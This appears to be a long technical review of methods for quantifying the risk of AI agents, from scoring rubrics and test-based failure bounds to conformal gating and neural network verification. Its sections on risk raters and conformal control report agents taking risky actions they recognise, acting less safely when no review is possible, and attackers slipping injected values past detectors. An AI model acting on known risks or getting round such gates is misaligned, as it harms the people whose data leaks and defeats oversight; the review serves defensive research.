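Other schemes score an agent once, before a company deploys it, and use the result to choose its controls. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including its autonomy, the sensitivity of its data and the ways data can leave. A rating of 3 on any dimension puts the agent in the highest of three tiers, as does full autonomy. In the paper's example, a decision support system averages 1.42 but goes in the highest tier because it may handle regulated data.

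Liu and colleagues also calculate the average, but under their rules it never helps to separate the low and medium tiers, although they say it does. An agent is in the low tier only if every rating is 1, and a single 2 is enough for the medium tier. This strict rule also does little to distinguish agents, since four of their seven examples are in the highest tier and none is in the lowest.

One of those examples, a commerce agent, shows how much the rule depends on the ratings. The rubric gives a 3 for "action authority" to any agent with full authority to execute transactions. Liu and colleagues describe commerce agents as making purchases and payments, but they rate their example 1, the rating for agents that only read or advise. That rating puts it in the medium tier, while a 3 would have put it in the highest.

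Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a score for financial institutions that depends on a "degree of autonomy":

$$R = 0.6 \, (I \times A) + 0.4 \, T$$

Here $I$ is the potential impact of a wrong output, from 1 to 10, and $A$ is the agent's autonomy, from 1 if a person approves every action to 5 if nobody reviews individual actions. $T$ is the sum of the weights of the agent's tools, which range from 0.5 for a tool that reads internal data to 5 for one that makes irreversible changes. The sum is capped at 20, which stops a long list of harmless tools from dominating the score. One of the paper's example agents has 60 read-only tools but scores only 9.2 out of a possible 38.

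For the office agent, suppose a leak has an impact of 7 and nobody reviews routine actions, so its autonomy rating is 4. Its tools might count for 0.5 (reading), 2.5 each (redacting and summarising) and 5 (sending email), or 10.5 in total. The score is $0.6 \times 28 + 0.4 \times 10.5 = 21$, which is in the middle tier of 15.2 to 28.5. If the employee has to approve every action, the autonomy rating falls to 1 and the score to 8.4, in the lowest tier. With an autonomy rating of 1, even an agent with an impact of 9 and the maximum tool score reaches only 13.4. Agents in the lowest tier need only a check on the distribution of their outputs before deployment, so much of the protection depends on whether the employee actually reads what she approves.

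Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj tested their framework in a simulation with 17 invented agents. The simulation showed how one agent's failure would block others that depend on it, and whether a monitor would notice changes in an agent's reasoning. They didn't test whether agents with higher scores cause more harm. The product $I \times A$ has the same weakness as the RPN, since $I$ and $A$ are both ordinal ratings.

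The Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, which shares the abbreviation ARC with the TrustX rubric but is unrelated to it, scores individual risks (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025, *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*). A team starts from what an agent can do, such as searching the web or running code, and looks up the associated risks in a register. The team then rates each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood and keeps those that reach the organisation's thresholds. For a hypothetical research agent, with thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, 10 of 38 risks remained. For a hypothetical coding agent, with the likelihood threshold lowered to 3, 25 of 48 remained.

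Setting separate thresholds for impact and likelihood avoids multiplying the two ratings, but it can exclude rare catastrophes. Under the research agent's thresholds, a risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3 would apparently not count as relevant. Khoo and colleagues leave validating the register's risks and controls to future work.

These scores each rate a whole agent, so none of them can distinguish an email containing the floor plan from one containing the budget. They can still help a company decide which agents need a checker on each action and how much testing to require first.

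### Repairs that depend on an RPN

Gaius, a small open-source project, uses the risk priority number (RPN) to decide whether software may repair a fault without asking. According to its *FMEA Framework*, the system automatically repairs faults with an RPN of up to 100. From 101 to 200 an agent assists, from 201 to 400 a user has to approve the repair, and above 400 a person takes over. Repairs that modify data and repairs of faults with a detection rating of 8 or more require approval whatever the RPN.

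There is no such override for severity. A hardware error in a graphics processor has the highest severity rating, 10, but its occurrence and detection ratings are 2 and 3. Its RPN is therefore 60, which puts it in the automatic band unless another override applies. The project also updates its ratings from experience, and a quick, successful repair lowers the occurrence rating. This could be misleading, because a fault that returns every morning and takes a minute to fix would gradually be rated as less frequent.

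### Who sets the numbers and what record remains

Whoever sets the weights largely decides what the agent may do, as the table of rules for the leaked budget shows. With the same ratings, the email goes out if privacy has the same weight as the other dimensions, but is referred to a person for review if privacy has five times their weight. A sales manager who wants quick quotes and a lawyer who handles leaks would probably choose different weights.

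In Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj's scheme, the head of the business line that uses the agent assigns the impact rating, and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns it. Khoo and colleagues have developers declare their system's capabilities, risks and controls on a form, which a central governance team checks and audits. The thresholds depend on the organisation's appetite for risk. In AURA, users can edit almost everything, including the weights, thresholds and safeguards. This makes it easy to adapt, but a company would have to decide for itself who may make the changes.

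Thresholds can also loosen with use. In AURA's sample case, if a user consistently approves sign-ups, the agent may later submit low-risk ones without asking. That is reasonable if the user considered each request, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that too many confirmations lead people to approve mechanically. It recommends asking only at meaningful decision points and showing the exact operation, the kinds of data involved, the sources that influenced the request and the alternatives. For the office agent, "Send budget.xlsx, confidential, to an outside address?" would be a much better question than "Allow this action?"

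After a leak, investigators need to know which ratings, weights and thresholds applied when the email went out. AURA stores scores and reasons for audit, but operators can edit and delete these entries, so its memory alone isn't proof of what the settings were. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj require a log that people can add to but can't alter without leaving a trace, and that risk staff can read independently of the business. They mention seven years as a typical retention period for the log, which contains the agent's stated reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Such a log also needs protection, because it would contain confidential text from the files the agent read.

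### Language models as risk raters

Language models seem fairly good at ranking hazards by severity. *CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act in physical settings, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 rate the severity of hazards from 1 to 10. The correlation between their rankings was 0.94, where 1 means the same order. People agreed with the resulting order in 93.3% of 30 pairs. But each pair came from two different severity levels, so the test excluded the closest comparisons. The two models, like the physicists who rated detection, may also have agreed partly because their training was similar.

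Raters can agree on the order of risks even when their scores are wrong. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) compared five models with human experts on 18 cybersecurity questions and found that the models rated the risks lower than the experts did. The experts may have been too cautious, but a company that sets its approval thresholds for human raters and then uses a model would approve more actions than it intended.

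The evidence on likelihood is more mixed. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested how well models explain likelihoods in ordinary language. GPT-5.4 had a calibration score of 0.96, but most other models did poorly, and no model scored above 0.40 at conveying uncertainty. By contrast, *Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports that panels of language models estimated the success rates of AI agents on cybersecurity tests with calibration errors of only 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. Those panels were given other agents' results on the same tests, and one of their largest errors came when an agent outperformed all of those others. A rater of office emails has no comparable data on past leaks.

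A company can create such data by labelling examples. *NEXUS* (2026) trained a simple statistical model to score agents' plans on a benchmark of 428 synthetic cases, then calibrated the scores, which reduced the calibration error by a factor of about 6.5. The system uses the score to decide how strongly to respond, rather than as the main detector. The probabilities describe the synthetic cases, so they would hold for an office's agents only if their plans were similar to those cases.

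A model may also recognise a risk and take it anyway. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 328 records of agents doing something risky with simulated tools. Models recognised the danger at least 98% of the time when the situation was described in general terms, and 60% to 88% of the time when they read the actual record. When they had to continue the task themselves from just before the risky action, they acted safely in only about 5% to 26% of cases.

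The gap suggests that an agent shouldn't be the only judge of its own actions. Tang and colleagues added a step that restated the situation in general terms, followed by a separate verifier, built on the same model as the agent, that criticised each proposed action. With GPT-4o, this raised the share of safe runs from 9% to 72%. Safety instructions alone raised it to 54%. The agent was about as helpful with the verifier as with the instructions. But every case came from a record with a risky action, so the experiment doesn't show how often the verifier would stop harmless work.

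Most of those models date from 2024, and newer ones do better. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to AURA, tested 20 models on 1,249 situations. The most capable proprietary models acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of cases when there was a safe way to do what the user asked. They acted unsafely in 27% to 40% of cases when there was no safe way and they should have refused, asked the user or suggested something else. Models that recognised a risk tended to act more safely, but not always.

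Shang and colleagues also changed one feature of a situation at a time. When they removed the chance for anyone to review an action before it took effect, 52.3% of the cases that models had previously handled safely became unsafe. An office agent might prepare the same email whether it goes to a drafts folder for approval or straight to the vendor, but the risk differs, so a rater has to know where the email will go.

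### What an uncalibrated score is good for

The best argument for scoring is that it covers harms nobody can specify in advance. A fixed rule can stop the agent from attaching files labelled confidential, but it is much harder to write a rule against hinting at the company's highest price in an email or revealing that a rival has made an offer. A language model can recognise many such cases without a definition, and an extra model call for each email costs little compared with having a person read it.

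But without calibration, the company can't tell how many leaks a threshold of 30 will let through, because a score of 28 in AURA doesn't mean a 28% chance of a leak. The company could lower the threshold to 25 and catch the email with the budget. To find out how many other leaks would still score below 25, it would have to check what happened after a sample of approved actions.

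## Estimating the probability of failure from tests

To replace a score with a probability, a company has to define a failure, decide which situations the probability covers, and count how often the agent fails. For the office agent, a failure could be emailing text from a confidential file to an outside address. The situations could be all the requests employees will make next quarter. The company then runs the agent on a sample of such requests, and people read the emails and count the leaks.

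A failure rate depends on the unit it is measured in. If one task in 20 leaks and each task takes 25 tool calls, the failure rate is 5% per task but only 0.2% per call, and a vendor could truthfully quote either. The rate also depends on where the agent is used. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert one site's rate into another's.

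### What a clean set of tests supports

Suppose the agent works through $N$ independent test tasks, each with the same unknown probability $p$ of a leak, and leaks in $k$ of them. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound $p_U$ is the leak probability at which a result this good, with $k$ leaks or fewer, would have only a small probability $\alpha$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i} \, p_U^{\,i} \, (1-p_U)^{N-i} = \alpha$$

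If there were no leaks, only the first term remains, so $(1-p_U)^N = \alpha$ and

$$p_U = 1 - \alpha^{1/N}$$

For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ is 0.05. After 300 clean tasks, the bound is 0.99%, which supports the claim "below 1%". The bound after $N$ clean tasks is approximately $3/N$, so claiming "below 0.01%" requires about 30,000 clean tasks. A single leak in 300 tasks raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the company would need 473 tasks in total, with no second leak, to get back below 1%.

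This means that if the true leak rate were above 1%, the chance of a clean result would have been at most 5%, as Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. It doesn't mean that the leak rate has a 95% probability of being below 1%.

Even a low failure rate can produce a leak if the agent takes many actions. If each action fails with probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ independent actions is $1-(1-p)^n$. At a true rate of 0.01% per action, the chance of at least one leak in 10,000 actions is 63%. To be 95% confident that the chance of a leak in 10,000 actions is below 5%, the company would need about 584,000 trials with no leaks.

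The trials also have to be independent. If 300 test emails come from ten long tasks, and the agent tends to get everything right or everything wrong within a task, the company has closer to ten trials than 300. Ten trials without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 26%.

In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) applied Clopper-Pearson bounds to the arguments of agents' tool calls, such as an email's recipient or a password. They warn that several arguments from one run may be correlated, which would make the bound too optimistic. Their data from six models also included only about 91 credentials, enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below about 3%. Claiming a rate below 1% would need about 300.

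### Why rare failures are out of reach

In the early 1990s, two papers argued that testing alone cannot demonstrate the failure rates that the most critical systems require. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers would expect to wait more than a million years for a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

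Testers can also fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. On this trend, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the one-in-a-billion target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

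Littlewood and Strigini explain that these returns diminish because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. A repair can also introduce a new fault. If the office team retrains its classifier after a leak, it can't simply count the clean tests of the old version towards the new one.

They also calculate what an observer with no earlier knowledge should expect after a clean test of length $t_0$. The probability of a further clean period of length $t$ is

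$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

so the odds are even that the system will last as long again. If we count tasks instead of hours, 300 clean tasks imply only about a 3% chance that the next 10,000 will all be clean. After 30,000 clean tasks the chance is 75%.

The office agent is easier to test than an aircraft. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but can be tested quickly. A system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second per test could reach their target in 1.3 years of testing. An office agent might receive a few hundred requests a day, and the company can test many copies at once on imitation files. Thirty thousand trials seem practical, and half a million may be affordable.

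In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing has moved the limits. They also deny having set a fixed limit, although other authors often cite them for a floor of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. But they add that as tests become cheap, more of the doubt concerns the test equipment and the "oracle", which is whatever decides whether each result was correct. If the people who check the office agent's emails miss half of all leaks, 300 apparently clean tasks show only that it leaks in fewer than 2% of tasks, which is twice the bound the company would calculate. More trials would lower the bound, but it would still be twice the company's figure.

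### Adding evidence from before the tests

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian statistics can combine that knowledge with the test results. The usual method needs a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. Few engineers could justify one, and when the tests produce no failures, the estimate depends heavily on the prior's shape.

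Conservative Bayesian inference needs much less prior information. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states only a confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is at or below an engineering goal $\epsilon$, and a lower bound on the failure rate that no real system could beat. Many prior distributions satisfy these two conditions, and the method uses the one that gives the claim the least support.

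When there are no failures, it is fairly easy to see what this worst case looks like. All the favourable belief sits exactly at $\epsilon$, where a clean record is least impressive, and all the unfavourable belief sits just above the claimed bound $p$, where a clean record is easiest to get by luck. The confidence in the claim after $n$ clean trials is then

$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

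Zhao and colleagues apply this to the claim that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a death for 95% confidence. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million.

The same formula gives the following numbers of clean tasks for the office agent, with an engineering goal of one leak in a million tasks.

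| Claim, at 95% confidence | No prior evidence (Clopper-Pearson) | 90% prior confidence in the goal | 10% prior confidence in the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 300 | 75 | 510 |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 | 750 | 5,100 |
| Below 0.01% | 30,000 | 7,500 | 52,000 |
| Below 0.0001% (the goal itself) | 3,000,000 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

In the last row, the assessor has expressed no belief about rates better than the goal. The worst case therefore puts all the favourable belief exactly at the goal, and even a failure-free record cannot move it lower.

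Prior evidence can therefore reduce the testing by three-quarters, but the company has to justify its 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this confidence on a simple safety subsystem that contains no machine learning, because engineers can verify it by ordinary means. In an office, this might be a short program on the mail server that allows outgoing attachments only from a folder of cleared files.

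A good track record is weaker evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, an observer with no other knowledge should give the next attempt a $(n+1)/(n+2)$ probability of success. After eight successful agents in a row, the ninth would have a 90% probability. But the company would have to know that all eight had met the goal of one leak in a million, which is hard to show. The ninth agent would also have to resemble the others, which is doubtful if it uses a new language model.

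Assessors can also build the evidence in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes schemes that limit a vehicle's early use to contain the risk, then use its safe operation to support more confident predictions. The office agent could start with one vendor and a few emails a day. When planning each stage, the probability of getting through the next month without a leak is more useful than a bound on the leak rate. Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive worst-case values for such probabilities in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

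### Setting a threshold with conformal methods

A company that scores actions before they run may care more about choosing an approval threshold that keeps the leak rate low than about measuring that rate. Conformal methods can set such a threshold even if the score is uncalibrated or not very good.

The original method, conformal prediction, produces a set of possible answers. Suppose the office has 99 files whose correct labels it knows. It gives each file a score that is higher when the classifier assigned less probability to the correct label, and uses the 90th lowest score as a cut-off. For a new file, it scores each possible label in the same way and keeps those at or below the cut-off, which may be "confidential", "ordinary" or both. If the new file is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100, the correct label will be missing from the set at most 10% of the time.

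That condition, called exchangeability, means that every order of the past and future cases is equally probable, so the new case could just as well have been one of the old ones.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method from missing labels to other kinds of loss. Let $\lambda$ be the highest score at which the agent may act without asking, and let $L_i(\lambda)$ be 1 if past task $i$ would have leaked under that threshold and 0 otherwise. The company picks the largest $\lambda$ for which

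$$\frac{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\lambda)}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With 999 past tasks and a target of 1%, the threshold can rise as long as no more than nine of those tasks would have leaked. The extra 1 in the formula counts the next task as a leak, so there are at most ten leaks among 1,000 tasks. If each of the 1,000 is equally likely to be the next one, the chance that the next task leaks is at most 1%. The formula also limits how low the target can be. With 99 past tasks, it can't be below 1%, even if none of them would have leaked.

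The proof requires that a higher threshold never reduces the loss. This holds if a leak counts forever, but not if the agent gets credit for withdrawing a shared link later in the task. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to stable procedures, roughly those where one extra case barely changes the result.

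The guarantee holds on average over both the next task and the sample of past tasks the company happened to collect. A company with an unlucky sample may choose a threshold that leaks 2% of the time, and it could not tell this from the calculation. In one experiment by Angelopoulos and colleagues, on finding polyps in medical images, the target was to miss 10% of polyp pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many of the splits probably slightly exceeded 10%.

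Rahman and colleagues also provide a stricter version that uses the Clopper-Pearson bound to choose the threshold. It gives 95% confidence that the specific threshold the company chose meets the target. For 999 tasks and a 1% target, it would allow four past leaks instead of nine.

### Conformal control of agents

An agent's actions within one task depend on each other, which makes its probability of failure harder to estimate from tests. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that applying conformal prediction separately at each step gives no guarantee for the whole run.

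*G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the whole run as one case. In its example, which is close to the office agent, an agent reads a private certificate, copies a field into a note and later emails the note outside the organisation. A gate scores each proposed action and stops the run when a score exceeds the threshold. The loss for the run is 1 if any harmful event occurred before the stop.

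The gate was tested on recorded runs of two small open models in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which the material an agent reads may contain hidden instructions. When the gate was calibrated on whole runs, average harm stayed below the budget. A comparison gate calibrated on harm per step kept per-step harm within its budget, but at three of the four reported settings, 13.3% to 22.5% of runs ended in harm, the same share as with no gate.

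At the strictest budgets, the method achieved this by stopping almost every run, especially with one of the two models. The guarantee limits harm but does not require useful work, so an agent that never acts satisfies it. With 492 calibration runs, the method also cannot guarantee any budget below about 0.2%. Yu and colleagues add that nobody has independently checked their record of which events were harmful.

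An average violation rate can also hide failures in the most dangerous part of an action. Rahman and colleagues found that fields such as recipients and account numbers made up about 12% of the fields in their data. If all the violations fall on those fields, a 1% budget across all fields allows a violation rate of about 8% in them. On one benchmark, a gate with a 10% overall budget had a violation rate of only 2.9% but let through every attacked recipient or account field.

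Setting a separate threshold for each type of field reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.7% to zero across six models from 2024 and 2025. But it also changed or blocked 30.6% of harmless fields. The share of tasks completed fell from 35.1% to 9.9% when the system rejected suspicious calls, and to 25.2% when it replaced suspicious values with trusted ones.

A company can't measure the error rate of a running system directly either, because it doesn't know the right answers at the time. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) makes this point about security agents and warns that the rate at which an agent refers cases to people generally differs from its error rate. The office could see referrals stay at 5% all month without knowing that leaks had doubled.

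### When the future differs from the tests

Exchangeability fails whenever new cases differ systematically from old ones. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which calibrates a failure detector for two-armed robots, acknowledges that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changing operator behaviour mean the guarantees do not strictly hold in use. Agents can also cause the change. If the office agent files its own summaries on the shared drive, it will soon read documents unlike any in the calibration set.

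When the cases shift, the expected loss rises by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, a standard result that Rahman and colleagues use. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. With a budget of 2% and a distance of 0.1, the bound on the expected loss becomes 12%. However, a company rarely knows the distance, and estimating it requires a sample of the new cases.

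*Coverage You Can Steer* (2026) lists several ways to handle changing inputs. Statisticians can reweight the old cases if they know how the mix of inputs has changed, or widen the bound if they know the most it could have changed. Adaptive conformal inference makes no assumptions about the data. It adjusts the threshold after each result, which controls the long-run error rate. To use it, the office would need someone to find out promptly whether each email had leaked, and the office could still have a disastrous week despite a good long-run average.

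Attackers are harder to deal with because they choose their inputs after the company has set its threshold. Rahman and colleagues simulated attackers who avoid leaving the exact text they want copied where the detector can find it. Under one simpler defence, with a threshold fixed on earlier attacks, the gate allowed values changed by the attacker in an average of 4.8% of all recipient and account fields, and 60% in the worst case, against a budget of 2%. Their own method, recalibrated on the new attacks, reduced this share to 0.04% but interfered with 84% of harmless fields.

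Their own thresholds stayed within budget in eight other tests with new attacks or new models, without recalibration. This is encouraging evidence, but they rightly don't call it a guarantee. They excluded attackers who optimise prompts using access to a model's internals.

The overall failure rate can also be low just because attacks are rare. If one email in 1,000 carries an attack and every attack succeeds, the failure rate is 0.1%, below a 1% target. Calibrating only on attacked cases gives a rate that doesn't depend on how common attacks are, provided future attacks resemble those in the sample.

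### FRIESA-K

Some risk scores include a calculated probability among their ingredients. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, propose FRIESA-K, which scores a path by which a failure spreads through a system:

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{F \, R_i \, E \, S \, A}{K}$$

The top line is the product of the threat's frequency, reachability and exploitability, the severity of the final consequence, and an amplification factor. $K$ measures how well the controls work. Karim and colleagues calculate it with a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current one. Their system moves between states such as safe, compromised, detected, contained and catastrophic, and cannot leave the catastrophic state. $K$ is the probability of reaching that state within a set time without the controls, divided by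 the probability with them.

In the main example, a warehouse robot receives corrupted sensor data, decides too late and may hit something. Over 0.75 seconds, the modelled probability of catastrophe is 0.506 with controls, and $K$ is 1.527, so the probability without controls must be about 0.77. The reported residual risk is 2,563,283.

This score has no unit, and Karim and colleagues say that it is useful only for comparison. It is large mostly because the severity value is 1.8 million. Setting severity at 1.8 instead would reduce the score to about 2.6 without making the robot any safer. Their 5,000 simulations gave a mean of 2,553,038 and a 95th percentile of 6,766,279, but these figures reflect the spread of the assumed inputs, not the results of 5,000 robot tests.

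Dividing by $K$ also discards useful information. Controls that cut the chance of catastrophe from 0.0077 to 0.0051 would have almost the same $K$ as controls that cut it from 0.77 to 0.51, although a robot with the latter would still crash about half the time once the fault begins. The 0.506 is more informative than the final score because it is the probability of a defined event within a defined time.

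The model's prediction is still only as good as its transition rates, such as how quickly the controls detect a fault. Karim and colleagues say that these rates need calibration for each domain, and they leave measuring the other factors to future work. A direct check would need relatively few trials because the predicted failures are so common. A hundred staged faults with the controls and a hundred without, using a padded obstacle, would probably be enough to tell a catastrophe rate of 51% from one of 77%.

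## Proving properties of a neural network

Tests leave most inputs untried, and an attacker needs only one that fails. Neural network verification tries to prove a claim about every input in a chosen set. If $f$ is the network, $X$ is the set of inputs and $Y$ is the set of safe outputs, the claim is

$$\forall x \in X: \; f(x) \in Y$$

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an equivalent definition, in which the output must stay out of an unsafe set. A verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in $X$ whose output is outside $Y$. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the claim.

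Suppose the office agent's file classifier has two parts. An embedding model turns each file into 30 numbers, called an embedding, and a small network turns those numbers into scores for "confidential" and "ordinary". $X$ could be every embedding in which each number is within 0.1 of the corresponding number in the budget file's embedding, and $Y$ every output in which "confidential" scores higher. A proof would cover all of the infinitely many embeddings in $X$.

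### Cases, bounds and branches

Most of a network's arithmetic is multiplying by fixed weights and adding, which linear programming handles easily. The activation functions between the layers are harder. A common one is $\text{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Each ReLU therefore has two cases, and the arithmetic is linear within each.

Exact methods search through these cases. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver picks a case for some of the ReLUs, checks whether a counterexample could fit those choices, and backtracks if none can. A mixed-integer solver represents each choice as a variable that must be 0 or 1. Both give the right answer given enough time, but $n$ ReLUs can produce $2^n$ combinations. With 300 ReLUs, that is about $2 \times 10^{90}$. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the problem is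 NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance quickly.

Bound propagation avoids the search by calculating a range for each neuron, layer by layer. The simplest version, interval arithmetic, records only the lowest and highest possible values. This is fast, but it ignores how neurons depend on each other. For example, consider a network that computes

$$\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x), \quad x \in [0, 1]$$

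The true output is always 0, but interval arithmetic returns $[-1, 1]$ because it gives each ReLU the range $[0, 1]$ and allows for one being 0 while the other is 1.

Linear bound propagation keeps each neuron's bounds as formulas in the input. On $[0, 1]$ the input is never negative, so both ReLUs equal $x$ and their difference is $x - x = 0$. A zonotope gives the same answer. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains that a zonotope describes a set as a centre plus movements along fixed directions, each scaled by a number between -1 and 1. Here $x = 0.5 + 0.5\epsilon$, and both ReLUs equal this expression with the same $\epsilon$, so their difference is again 0.

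If $x$ can also be negative, say anywhere in $[-1, 1]$, no single line matches the ReLU. A verifier can enclose it between the lines $x/2$ and $(x+1)/2$, which puts the difference between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, better than the interval result but still not exact. Branch and bound then splits the range at 0. Below 0 both ReLUs are 0, and above 0 both are $x$, so the difference is 0 in each half. Modern verifiers alternate between bounding and splitting, and split further only where the bounds are too loose to settle the claim.

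The example also shows the difference between soundness and completeness. Suppose the specification is that the output stays below 0.4 on $[0, 1]$. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1, so it can't confirm this and returns "unknown". The method is sound because it never certifies a network that violates the specification, but it is incomplete because it can fail to confirm a specification that holds, as it does here. An "unknown" is therefore not evidence that the network is unsafe. Branch and bound can be complete for ReLU networks, but in practice it may run out of time and also return "unknown".

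### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

The best-known early success involved ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype used 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Each network takes five inputs that describe the aircraft and a nearby intruder, including their speeds and courses. It then scores five possible pieces of advice, such as a turn or "clear of conflict", which means the aircraft can keep its course.

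Before 2017, tools for proving properties of neural networks could handle only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. While searching for a solution, Reluplex lets a ReLU's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, then corrects them. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary, which *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) calls "lazy" splitting. Many ReLUs never needed splitting, which reduced the search by at least an order of magnitude.

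Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that the networks always advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never do so when it is close and on a collision course. Engineers could write down what the aircraft should do in these cases because the inputs are physical quantities. The proofs still assume that the sensors measure those quantities correctly.

Some of the original checks took days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools each settled all 186 standard ACAS Xu claims with a limit of 116 seconds per claim, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

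### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Those results come from an annual competition, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The field is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams, and the 2026 rankings include 13 tools.

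The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 claims in the main track, or 94%. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108, and the organisers marked none of its answers wrong. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

The table shows the winner's results on six sets of claims.

| Network | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled or wrong |
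|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers trained to be provably robust | Not listed | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGGNet16 has over a thousand times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but some of its claims concern a change to a single pixel, which makes them easier to verify. The success rates also depend on how researchers chose the claims. For the provably robust classifiers, they deliberately included many claims that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds, and for the vision transformers, they removed the easy claims.

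Training a network to be provably robust can also reduce its accuracy. One of these classifiers correctly classified 83.5% of small photographs, and verification confirmed that for 66% the answer was correct and would stay the same if every pixel changed by up to 2 brightness steps out of 255. A network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8 steps correctly classified only 57.2%, and verification confirmed 35.5% as correct and robust to changes of that size.

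The verifiers themselves contain errors. The competition's organisers award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one, but they still counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Of these, 86 were on the sentence classifiers. The winner had one such answer, on a benchmark designed to hide counterexamples from standard searches.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 claims in the vision transformer benchmark, compared with 123 for the winner. But the researchers who built the benchmark had removed cases with known counterexamples, so a program that always answered "proved" might have done equally well. Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere.

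Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Checking a claimed proof is harder, so the organisers hope to eventually require verifiers to produce proofs that can be checked separately.

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Many verifiers reason about real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) explains that rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. In single precision, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. If a classifier labelled a file confidential when this sum exceeded 0.5, the label would depend on the order in which the hardware added the numbers.

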